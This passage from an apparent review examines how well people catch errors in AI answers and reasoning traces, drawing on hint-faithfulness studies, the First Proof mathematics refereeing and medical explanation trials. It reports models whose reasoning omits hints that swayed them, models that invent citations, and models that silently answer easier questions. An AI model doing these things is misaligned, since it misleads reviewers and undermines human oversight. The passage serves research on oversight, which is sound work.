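One question, about a man who runs several 60-metre sprints, shows why the task is so hard. The marked sentence gives the length of each sprint. The correct choice is an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step, though a reader would naturally choose the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Deleting the remark led the model to discuss what to find first instead. Deleting the restatement had no such effect, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the original question.

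The test therefore measures whether people can predict which deletion will change the next sentence. The results show that a sensible reading of a trace is a poor guide to how each sentence influenced the model. They don't show that people misunderstood the calculation, or that the remark about breaking down the problem affected the final answer.

A trace may also omit an influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion from the user, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Across 12 open models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. Three grading methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

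Reviewers who read only the justification in the final answer will usually miss a hint that influenced it, whereas those who also see the reasoning trace will often find the hint mentioned. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search to check 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning trace mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in another 11.8%, neither mentioned it. These figures probably overstate how often the traces disclose the hint's influence, because a trace can mention a hint without showing that it decided the answer.

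Suppose a user suggests that the answer is B, and the model argues for B without mentioning the suggestion. A reviewer can still check each step. But the model might have argued for C if the user had suggested C, so the reviewer should not treat the argument as evidence of how the system works or as an independent second opinion.

Unfaithful reasoning does more damage when the answer depends on weighing evidence. A model that favours one diagnosis because the doctor mentioned it could list only the symptoms that fit. Every statement might be true and every step reasonable, so a reviewer would have to know which symptoms were missing to notice the problem.

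### Whether easier checking is enough

Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments suggest a more hopeful view, that people accept wrong answers because checking takes too much effort and stop accepting them once checking is easy. The book-review results in Bansal and colleagues' study fit this view well. Explaining the AI's choice improved participants' accuracy on the reviews it got wrong by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were easy for people to recognise unaided, and the researchers suggest that participants learned from them to rely less on the AI.

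When people rejected ChatGPT's wrong explanations in a study by Si and colleagues, the most common reason, in 40.7% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then listed facts that made it true. A careful reader can notice this without knowing the subject. Current models presumably make such obvious mistakes less often, which would leave lay readers with fewer errors they can catch.

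The effort of checking does not fully explain why reviewers accept wrong answers, though. In Si and colleagues' study, participants who saw both the Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanation spent as long on each claim as those who saw only the passages, so they probably read the evidence. When ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. With 16 people in each group, that gap could be chance, but the results don't suggest that having the evidence cancelled the effect of the explanation.

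Making sources easier to consult may also change attitudes more than decisions. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links claims in an AI's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. People trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. They were short of time, which may have kept them from acting on their doubts.

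The hiring study is harder to explain with Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. Participants already had the missing rating and knew that the AI lacked it, so they could easily see the gap in its reasoning. They still had to decide how much the rating should count against the recommendation, and they couldn't use the reasoning to check that. The theory correctly predicts that such reasoning would not help, but it does not by itself predict that people would defer to the AI more. Explaining the increased deference seems to require the further assumption that people treat reasoning as a sign of competence.

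Showing reviewers arguments on both sides is one way to help them reject wrong answers. When Si and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's cases for and against each claim instead of its ordinary explanation, accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where that explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. At those rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. People mostly chose the side they found more convincing, so persuasive writing could still mislead them.

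### Deciding before reading

A reviewer can also form a view before seeing the AI's. Asking for the person's own answer first is an example of "cognitive forcing", a term for designs that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and others in which such designs reduced overreliance but took more effort.

Chen, Gao and Liang used this safeguard in every round of the hiring task, and paid for the first decision as well as the final one. Reasoning still raised agreement with the AI, so deciding first is not enough to prevent persuasion. Because all the groups decided first, the experiment can't show whether the effect would have been larger without that step.

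Committing to a full answer first also loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save, because working out that answer takes as long as it would without the AI. A rough expectation, like the borrower's two limits on the loan payment, takes far less time. But it requires some knowledge of the subject, so a patient with no idea what a normal dose would be can't form one.

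## How knowledge of the subject helps a reviewer find the error

In the simplest case, a reviewer who knows the subject finds an error because they know roughly what the answer should be. A specialist may also know that a stated fact is false, that a rule doesn't cover the case, or that the argument doesn't address something important. How much subject knowledge a review needs depends on the kind of error the model has made.

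### Five ways to get a deadline wrong

Suppose a woman slips in an English shop on 12 May 2023 and breaks her wrist. An assistant at her solicitor's office asks a model for the last day she can start a court claim. An adult in England normally has three years, so the answer is 12 May 2026. The table lists five errors the model could make, two of which change a fact about the accident.

| Kind of error | What the model writes | What a reader needs to see it |
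|---|---|---|
| Slip | "Three years from 12 May 2023 is 12 May 2025." | Only the text |
| False premise | "The limit for injury claims is six years." | The fact that the limit is three years (six is for most broken contracts) |
| Misapplied rule | "The limit is three years," although she fell during an international flight | Knowledge that a treaty sets a two-year limit for such accidents |
| Omission | "The limit is three years," with no mention that she was 16 | Knowledge that a child's three years start at 18 |
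| Wrong question | "The papers must reach the shop by 12 September 2026." | Knowledge that starting a claim and delivering the papers have separate deadlines |

Anyone who can add three to 2023 can find the slip in the written steps. The steps also state the false premise, which the assistant can check in a few minutes by looking up the time limit for injury claims.

Looking up a rule may do harm when the model has misapplied it. The three-year limit is real and the model has quoted it correctly, so an assistant who checks it will probably become more confident in the model's answer. To find the error, the assistant would have to know, or at least suspect, that accidents on flights have a separate rule.

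When the model's steps omit something, the assistant has nothing to look up. The same steps would be correct for a woman of 30 but are wrong for a girl of 16, and rereading them won't reveal that her age matters. They help only a reader who already knows this, who can see that the steps leave her age out. The date alone would not have shown that. Lay readers in Park and colleagues' experiment had the same difficulty with missing premises.

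When a model answers the wrong question, the mistake can be obvious or almost impossible to see. If the model had discussed whether the shop was to blame, the assistant would have noticed at once. But starting a claim and delivering the papers sound like the same thing to someone who doesn't know the subject, and that person might put 12 September in the diary and lose the claim.

### Where to look when time is short

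Knowledge of the subject also affects which parts of an argument a reviewer chooses to read closely. Suppose a trace has 20 steps, one of them wrong, and the reviewer has time to inspect four. A non-expert who chooses at random will include the faulty step 20% of the time. If they recognise half of the errors they inspect, they find this one 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time. An expert might include the faulty step 70% of the time and recognise 90% of the errors they inspect, which gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. These figures are invented, but they separate the expert's advantage in choosing steps from their advantage in recognising errors.

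| Steps inspected | Reader who recognises 50% | Reader who recognises 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Four at random | 10% | 18% |
| The expert's four | 35% | 63% |
| All 20 | 50% | 90% |

With these figures, choosing the right steps to inspect helps more than being able to recognise the error. A non-expert who inspected the four steps the expert chose would find the error 35% of the time, while an expert who inspected four random steps would find it 18% of the time. If both have time to inspect all 20 steps, the expert goes from being more than six times as likely as the non-expert to find the error to less than twice as likely. Experiments with four-step arithmetic solutions therefore can't show most of the expert's advantage, because people can read every step.

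The calculation covers only errors that are in a particular step. An omission isn't in any of the 20 steps, so a reader who only inspects steps one by one will not find it, no matter how many they read.

### How experts read, and how much they miss

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians as they decided whether short proofs were valid. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features of the argument. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were trying to work out the unstated reason one line followed from another. A misapplied theorem is a fault in that unstated reason, and both lines may look fine separately. But eye movements show only where people looked, and the mathematicians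 sometimes disagreed about whether even these short proofs were valid.

Intelligence and a search engine are a poor substitute for subject knowledge on hard questions. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein and colleagues had specialists write multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, even with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The question writers earned more for questions that non-experts got wrong, so the gap is probably wider than on ordinary questions. The participants were also finding answers rather than checking someone else's reasoning.

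Experts also miss many errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer, which suggests that the averages are not low merely because some reviewers stopped listing errors once they had found enough to reject a paper. Compared with this detection rate of about 30%, the 63% in the calculation looks optimistic.

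Even graders who find the same error may disagree about how much it matters. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the American mathematical olympiad and had two experts mark 48 of the solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

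### Fluent proofs that fail at a specialist step

The most detailed record so far of experts checking what AI models write comes from research mathematics. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own unpublished research, each of which they had already answered with a proof of about five pages or less. They put the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and the person who had posed each question commented on the best answer without formally grading it. They described two answers as correct or essentially correct, one of them better than the author's own, and most of the others as seriously flawed.

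A second batch followed in June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports 39 solutions by four AI systems to ten new problems. Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, with two or three per solution. The editors accepted 17 as essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions, and at least one system succeeded on seven of the ten problems. The referees repeatedly found that solutions covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest step.

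All five kinds of error from the legal example appear in these two batches. In the most visible case, a solution to a problem about stretching one four-dimensional box onto another stated two false inequalities on its first page. If both boxes grow by a factor c, one side of each inequality grows as c⁴ and the other as c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. A reader can find this error without knowing the field, just as a school pupil can object to an equation that sets an area equal to a volume.

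False premises were harder to see. Martin Hairer's question in the first batch was, roughly, whether a certain probability distribution from physics and a shifted copy of it agree about which events have probability zero. The model assumed that the distribution was equivalent in this sense to a simpler one, which is false in three dimensions, and then reasoned correctly to the wrong answer. In the problem about boxes, another system quoted a theorem almost identical to the statement it had to prove and attributed it to a real paper by the mathematician who posed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. A patient non-expert could have discovered that by looking up the cited proposition in the paper, whereas finding the error in Hairer's example requires knowledge of the theory.

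The model misapplied the rule in a problem about an equation with random noise. It needed a property to hold at every point, but it cited a result that guarantees the property only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions of total probability zero. The solution describes this property as the key point. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would find the error subtle. The cited source is real and the result is relevant, but the result differs from what the model needed by the word "almost".

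The clearest omission was in a solution that the referees called generally lucid and readable. It covered the easy material at length but replaced the main argument with one vague paragraph about standard arguments, citing important works that had nothing to do with the claim. One of the referees who accepted another solution as essentially flawless found it quite difficult to check line by line. Reviewers who judged these two solutions by how easy they were to read would have misjudged both.

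Several models answered an easier question than the one Paul Nelson had asked, which was whether a single function works for every object in a large family. In some attempts, the models constructed a different function for each object, a problem with a well-known solution. They pointed out the change in only some of these attempts.

Most flawed proofs contained few separate errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a paper on automated proof checking, used 16 refereed First Proof solutions, excluding those from one system whose proofs each had a large number of errors. Thirteen of the 16 were flawed, and referees reported 24 distinct errors in them, fewer than two per flawed proof. Referees may stop listing errors after finding a fatal one, as the medical reviewers may have done.

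### Knowing that a gap exists before finding it

Some of the mathematicians could tell that a proof had failed before they found the error. Mohammed Abouzaid had asked whether a certain kind of surface made of flat faces can always be smoothed. The best answers correctly smoothed the surface near each corner and then joined the pieces. Abouzaid comments in the first *First Proof* report that a gap had to exist, because the model had moved the surroundings of each corner and edge into a standard position without discussing whether these choices were compatible.

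Abouzaid knew that joining the pieces was the difficult part, and he saw that one of the model's answers had dealt with it too quickly. He then read carefully until he found the error. The answer included the claim that one can choose regions around the edges that do not overlap the regions around the corners. Since every edge ends at a corner, the regions must overlap. The mistake is easy to understand once someone has pointed it out.

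Other authors used different shortcuts:

- Nikhil Srivastava had asked about an inequality for a polynomial built from two others. The proof examined a key quantity for the combined polynomial but never for the original two, and it never used the condition that all their roots are real. The inequality is false without that condition, so the argument could not have worked.
- Shmuel Weinberger noticed that the models' proofs relied on only two properties of a space. A published example has both properties together with the kind of group that the proofs were trying to rule out, so every proof of this type must fail.
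- Nelson tested one answer's strategy in the simplest case, where it broke down. To locate the error, he looked for the first place where the model claimed a stronger property than is generally true.

Each shortcut reduces the search. Srivastava and Weinberger could reject a whole approach without checking its details, and Nelson knew what kind of statement to look for. In terms of the earlier calculation, these shortcuts raise the chance that the reviewer inspects the faulty step. They also show that a reviewer can find an omission by asking what a correct argument would have to use and then checking whether this one uses it.

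These mathematicians had an unusual advantage, though, because they had already solved the problems. The referees of the second batch compared many of the solutions with the human proof, so they also had a correct argument to hand. A doctor or lawyer who consults a model usually has no correct answer to compare with. Even with this advantage, the specialists were sometimes unsure. The referees could not agree whether to reject one solution or ask for major revisions. It relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. After spending a lot of time on this fact, they concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

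Knowledge of the subject also prevents false alarms. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested language models as checkers on 21 proofs, most of them connected with First Proof. Ten of the proofs were invalid, and an ordinary prompt caught eight of these. The other two contained false mathematical claims that looked rigorous, and the model lacked the knowledge to identify them as false. A stricter method, which required the model to justify every step in writing, rejected all ten but also failed to approve three of the 11 valid proofs.

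The stricter checker raised its objections because it did not account for the field's conventions. In Weinberger's question, for example, specialists take it for granted that the groups are linear, meaning that they can be represented by matrices. The proof relied on this without stating it, so the checker reported a missing assumption. These checkers were models, but a careful newcomer to the field might well make the same complaint. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject has trouble telling an omission that ruins an argument from one that every specialist would fill in automatically.

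### Whether machine errors mislead experts

In *Domain expertise doesn't save you from bad AI output*, the blogger rlsutter doubts that expertise gives this much protection. rlsutter argues that senior professionals check a junior colleague's work by recognising familiar signs of trouble, such as an odd citation or a claim that doesn't fit the method, and that a model's mistakes lack these signs. An invented reference has a plausible journal, date and authors, and an argument can be structured like expert reasoning even though its claims don't connect. The expert therefore feels as confident as they would with a good colleague's draft, but has less reason to.

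He adds that practice won't necessarily correct this. Someone who has reviewed 500 AI reports without learning which ones were wrong has become more confident but no more accurate.

Part of this argument is convincing. A reader can reasonably expect a person who writes out the easy steps of a proof carefully to take the same care with the hard ones, but the second batch of First Proof shows that this expectation fails for current models. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) also reports that what proofs cite is nearly twice as similar between two AI runs as between an AI proof and a human one. This difference in style does not show that the errors differ or that experts overlook them.

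rlsutter's evidence is less direct. He mentions a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which wrong AI assessments of mammograms influenced radiologists at every level of experience, and more than 600 cases in which courts penalised lawyers over invented citations. The radiologists may have deferred to the AI, rather than missed the errors because they were unfamiliar. The lawyers seem to have failed to check the citations, since a lawyer who searches for an invented case will not find it, however plausible its name.

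The First Proof comments suggest that unfamiliar errors undermine some expert methods much more than others. A reviewer's impression that a draft "reads like" competent work depends on who usually writes that way. Srivastava's objection that the proof never used a necessary condition would be equally valid whether a student, a colleague or a model wrote the proof. Experts who rely on checks like this are less likely to be misled by unfamiliar errors, but such checks take time, and rlsutter's warning is mainly about busy people who trust a quick impression.

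First Proof cannot show how often such people make mistakes. The referees of the second batch knew that AI systems had written the solutions, and met at Harvard for two days specifically to grade them. Nobody planted the errors, so any error that every referee missed is absent from the reports, and the proportion they caught is unknown. A better test would plant typical human errors, as Schroter and colleagues did, and typical model errors in comparable papers, then compare how many of each kind experts find.

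### Knowing how a particular model fails

A reviewer can know a subject well without knowing what a given model tends to get wrong, and the reverse is also possible. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, tried to set out the second kind of knowledge by sorting the First Proof authors' comments into four types of failure:

- The model invents a paper, a lemma or an attribution.
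- It asserts an important claim as background knowledge, with neither a proof nor a source. They call this "premise smuggling".
- It solves a related, easier problem without saying so.
- It carries out each local step correctly but never checks that the pieces fit together, as in Abouzaid's question about surfaces.

The paper overstates the comments when it describes the models as consistently wrong, because the comments include the two favourable verdicts. The list is still useful because it suggests checks that a reviewer who knows no topology can make: opening each cited paper, comparing the final statement with the original question, and asking for a proof wherever the model has written "by standard arguments".

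Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tested how much such warning signs help. They generated eight proofs for three of the questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a less capable model than those in First Proof, and one person read them all. Every proof contained at least one unsupported claim that the argument depended on, but the reader confirmed no invented citations. In one proof, the model made the same false assumption that Hairer had criticised and introduced it as "a fundamental result".

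They then had a program search the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and a second language model judged whether each one hid a gap. According to the human reader, all five gaps it confirmed were genuine, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the first model had applied a real theorem, formula or body of results outside the setting in which it holds, without using any such phrase. With only eight proofs and one reader, the percentages mean little, but the misses are what one would expect if warning signs help a reviewer decide where to look and only knowledge of the subject lets the reviewer see that a theorem's conditions fail.

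In the earlier calculation, good knowledge of a model's habits might help a non-expert choose the same four steps as the expert, which would raise their chance of finding the error from 10% to 35%. The remaining gap to the expert's 63% comes from recognising the error on sight. Specialists can put some of the knowledge this requires into written rules for less expert reviewers, and a formal proof, which a computer can check, removes the need for much of it.

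Knowledge of a model's habits also goes out of date faster than knowledge of a subject. The invented lemmas that Andrew Blumberg reported from the stronger models did not clearly appear in the Gemini 2.5 Flash proofs, although the sample is too small to tell whether this was due to the model or the choice of questions. Systems also change within months. In First Proof's third batch, released on 14 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems and a system called ProofCouncil solved nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Solutions could count as correct despite minor errors that were easy to fix. By that standard, most of the proofs from these two systems were sound, so a reviewer who had learned to expect failure from February's systems would be out of date by the autumn.

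According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the evaluation of the third batch also included the burden a wrong proof places on its reader. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a system that declined to submit a proof received zero. The burden can be heavy even for specialists. One referee in the second batch estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair a single solution whose approach was correct.

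A reviewer learns a model's habits by finding out which of its answers were wrong. A specialist who is new to a model therefore knows little about its habits, while a frequent user with no training in the subject may know a good deal. In the solicitor's office, an assistant who has used the model for months may know to look up every case it cites, but a reviewer has to know the law on time limits to think of asking for the client's date of birth.

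## Whether experts or non-experts gain more

A lawyer who knows the rules on time limits will catch more of an AI model's wrong deadlines than a legal assistant who doesn't. But the lawyer might have caught the same errors from the date alone, so this doesn't show that the model's reasoning helped the lawyer more than it helped the assistant.

The gain from shown reasoning is the share of wrong answers a reviewer catches with the reasoning in view, minus the share the same reviewer would catch from the answer alone. Someone who catches 40 of 100 wrong answers without the reasoning and 55 with it has gained 15 percentage points. The comparison must use the same AI answers in both conditions. A study that compares doctors with and without an AI measures the value of the AI's advice as a whole. False alarms, where a reviewer rejects a correct answer, also matter because a reviewer who rejects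 every answer catches every error.

An increase in errors caught is different from time saved and from final performance. If reading the steps of the small firm's tax calculation reveals the same errors as redoing it, the steps save 50 minutes but don't help the reviewer catch more errors. A reviewer who goes from catching 80% of errors to 85% improves much less than one who goes from 10% to 50%, but still catches far more errors.

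### How the answer depends on the errors

A reviewer can catch some errors from the text alone, such as the date error that put three years from May 2023 in May 2025. Catching others requires outside knowledge, such as the rule that made the client's age matter. The catch rates below are invented.

| Kind of error | Reviewer | Answer only | With reasoning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the text | Non-expert | 10% | 70% | 60 |
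| Visible in the text | Expert | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| Needs outside knowledge | Non-expert | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Needs outside knowledge | Expert | 50% | 80% | 30 |

If nine in ten errors are visible, the non-expert gains 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54 points and the expert gains 30. If only one in ten is visible, the non-expert gains 6 and the expert still gains 30. They gain the same amount when half the errors are visible.

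The expert catches more errors in every case, but seeing the reasoning narrows the expert's lead from 49.5 points to 25.5 when most errors are visible and widens it from 45.5 points to 69.5 when most are hidden. Two experiments on the same reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about who gains more if the errors were arithmetic slips in one and missing premises in the other.

The table also assumes that reasoning never does harm. A fuller account is

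gain = (1 − u) × r − u × s,

where u is the share of errors the reviewer catches from the answer alone, r the chance that the reasoning reveals an error the reviewer would have missed, and s the chance that it makes the reviewer drop a correct objection. With s at zero, r for visible errors is 60/90, or 67%, for the non-expert and 30/40, or 75%, for the expert. The expert makes better use of the reasoning but gains less because fewer errors are left to find. If the reasoning also made both reviewers drop one correct objection in five, the expert's gain would fall from 30 points to 18 and the non-expert's only from 60 to 58. Experts have more correct objections to lose, though they may also be harder to talk out of them.

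### Arrows on chest X-rays

Emergency doctors often have to read chest X-rays at night, when no radiologist is on duty. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who regularly read X-rays but have little formal training in doing so. Each doctor reviewed eight cases with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. In half the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area on which the diagnosis was based. The researchers told some doctors that the findings and diagnosis came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

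Arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042) and the radiologists' by 3.41 points (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues did not test whether the two gains differ, and the gap of about two points between them could easily be chance, so these results don't show that arrows help only non-radiologists. The radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI, they were right in 94.6% of cases, compared with 86.8% for the non-radiologists. On the hardest case, arrows seemed to help the radiologists as well.

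All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a doctor who agreed with every proposed diagnosis would have scored 100%. The experiment shows that arrows make doctors somewhat more willing to accept correct advice, but it didn't test whether arrows help them catch errors. Gaube and colleagues chose this ideal case deliberately. In one of their earlier studies, which used the same cases, doctors often failed to dismiss wrong advice, and the researchers expect that the doctors in this experiment would have too.

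An arrow also differs from written reasoning because it shows the doctor where to look but gives no premise or inference to check. A radiologist can look at the spot and see that the lung there is healthy, but a doctor who doesn't know what healthy tissue looks like there can see only that the AI has pointed at something.

### Feature scores for lung cancer

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a usability test in which ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other doctors, including general oncologists and residents, predicted whether immunotherapy would control a patient's cancer. One specialist and one non-specialist assessed each of 100 past patients. They made a first prediction from the clinical data and any available images, and a second after seeing a statistical model's prediction with SHAP scores. These scores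 estimate how much each factor, such as a blood value or a tumour in the liver, raised or lowered the model's prediction.

| | Specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity without the tool | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity with the tool | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Rise in the odds of a correct prediction | 23% | 53% |
| Wrong suggestions followed | 72.2% | 63.6% |

Sensitivity is the share of successfully treated patients for whom the doctors predicted success. It rose by 15 percentage points for the specialists and 13 for the non-specialists, so the groups benefited about equally. The odds of a correct prediction seem to have risen more for the non-specialists, but neither group's rise was statistically significant.

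Sensitivity is a poor guide here because a doctor can raise it by predicting success more often. Treatment controlled the cancer in 65 of the 100 patients, so a doctor who predicted success for everyone would have had perfect sensitivity and 65% accuracy. With the tool, the 20 doctors together improved from 57% accuracy to the same 65%, and they became slightly worse at recognising patients whom the treatment would not help.

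The last row is the closest measure of errors caught, and the specialists did worse on it, rejecting about 28% of the wrong suggestions compared with 36% for the non-specialists. This result would fit Chen, Gao and Liang's guess that experts might be less resistant when an AI uses the terms of their field, but it could also be due to chance, since each group made only 100 assessments and the model was wrong in only some of them. The effect of the scores themselves is unknown because no doctor saw the model's prediction without them. Like arrows, the scores are not an argument, because they can show that the model gave great weight to one blood value but not why that value should matter for this patient.

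### Written explanations of skin diagnoses

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested written explanations on both lay people and doctors. The 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and an image classifier labelled ten of them correctly. One group saw only the classifier's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images with the same label, or an explanation supporting the prediction, written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

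The table shows how people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with judging the images without AI.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gives the right one. The gain from the written explanation is therefore −21.1 − (−14.6) = −6.5 points, so people caught fewer errors with it. After adjusting for differences such as age and experience of skin disease, the researchers estimated the loss at about five points, with a 95% interval that barely excludes zero.

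Lay people's overall accuracy nevertheless rose by 7.7 points with the written explanation and 4.8 with the prediction alone, because the AI was usually right. At these rates, the explanation leads to more correct verdicts than the prediction alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A company that measured only overall accuracy would adopt the explanation without noticing that its users had become worse at spotting mistakes.

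In one case, the classifier took a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma. The reasons in its written explanation included a mismatch between the two halves of the mole. A reader could look at the photograph and more or less agree, but catching the error required knowing that some harmless moles also look like this. The invented table gives non-experts no gain on such errors, and this experiment suggests that the true gain can be negative. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account from MIT IMES, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

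### Whether the doctors resisted the errors

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin condition in a photograph without a list of options. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it, which the researchers interpret as resilience. The lead author, Xuhai Xu, works at Columbia, whose DBMI published the article *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In it, he says that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced readers the explanation may itself become part of the evidence.

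That is plausible, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose, since their first diagnosis, made without AI, was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who replaces a wrong diagnosis of eczema with the AI's wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease has followed bad advice, but their accuracy score doesn't change.

The researchers also recruited 320 medical students to compare levels of training on the same task. They classed participants who answered correctly only when the AI was right as deferential. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But this measure also counts students who rejected the AI's wrong diagnoses and gave different wrong ones. Each person saw only two or three wrong suggestions, so the students may have looked more deferential partly because they knew less dermatology.

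The physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did help physicians judge how certain to be. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. Physicians whose confidence matches their accuracy know better which patients to refer to a dermatologist, and counting the errors they catch would not measure this benefit.

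The share of physicians who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its diagnosis and written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they decided first. Final accuracy did not differ reliably between the two orders, so it is uncertain whether seeing the AI's output first made their diagnoses worse.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a reasoning trace. They asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience, to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked without AI. Others saw one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

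Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning steps were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to a better ability to notice and correct the model's errors, but their figures don't support that explanation. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with steps, compared with 25.0% or 30.6% of those without, depending on whether the brief text that came with the diagnosis was correct. Radiologists who saw the steps therefore caught about the same share of errors or slightly fewer.

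The improvement came from GPT-4's correct diagnoses, which radiologists followed 91% to 94% of the time when they saw the steps and 81% to 90% when they didn't. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15, so the radiologists who saw the steps had better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases on which the model was consistently right or consistently wrong in every format, the steps made no significant difference. With a statistical adjustment that used all the cases, the steps still showed an advantage.

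The list of five diagnoses was much more misleading. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that listing specific diagnoses discourages doctors from thinking of others. If so, even long experience protects reviewers much less when the format limits what they consider.

The results for general radiologists and those with a subspecialty, such as brain imaging, can't show which group gained more from seeing the AI's steps, because many radiologists belonged to both groups and the groups' results came from different sets of cases. For subspecialists working on cases in their own area, steps raised accuracy by 13.0 points over no AI and the diagnosis alone raised it by 7.9, a difference of about five points. For general radiologists across all cases, the advantage of steps over the diagnosis alone just missed statistical significance.

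Specialists can benefit from explanations in other settings. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with only an AI's prediction and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation, with cancers and harmless moles weighted equally. With the explanation, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The pattern was different for rare blood diseases. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The benefit shrank markedly when the models' answers were biased, and adding chain-of-thought reasoning did not restore it. Because the main result concerns the diagnoses rather than the reasoning, it shows which physicians benefit from good advice but not whether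 specialists are better at catching bad advice.

### What the reasoning costs in time

Medical studies provide less evidence about time than about accuracy. Gaube and colleagues did not record how long doctors spent on each X-ray, though they suspect that arrows would speed up both groups. Spitzer and colleagues used decision time only to check that it did not explain their results. GPT-4's step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. At 200 words a minute, the extra text takes about 38 seconds to read, or nearly 13 minutes over 20 cases. An expert who skims the steps for a doubtful inference might take less time.

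A 2024 trial, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, gave some of its 50 physicians access to a language model. Physicians with access averaged 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those without it, and scored 76%, compared with 74%. Both differences could be due to chance. The trial tested access to a model that physicians could question as they liked, so it doesn't show whether reading the model's reasoning saves time.

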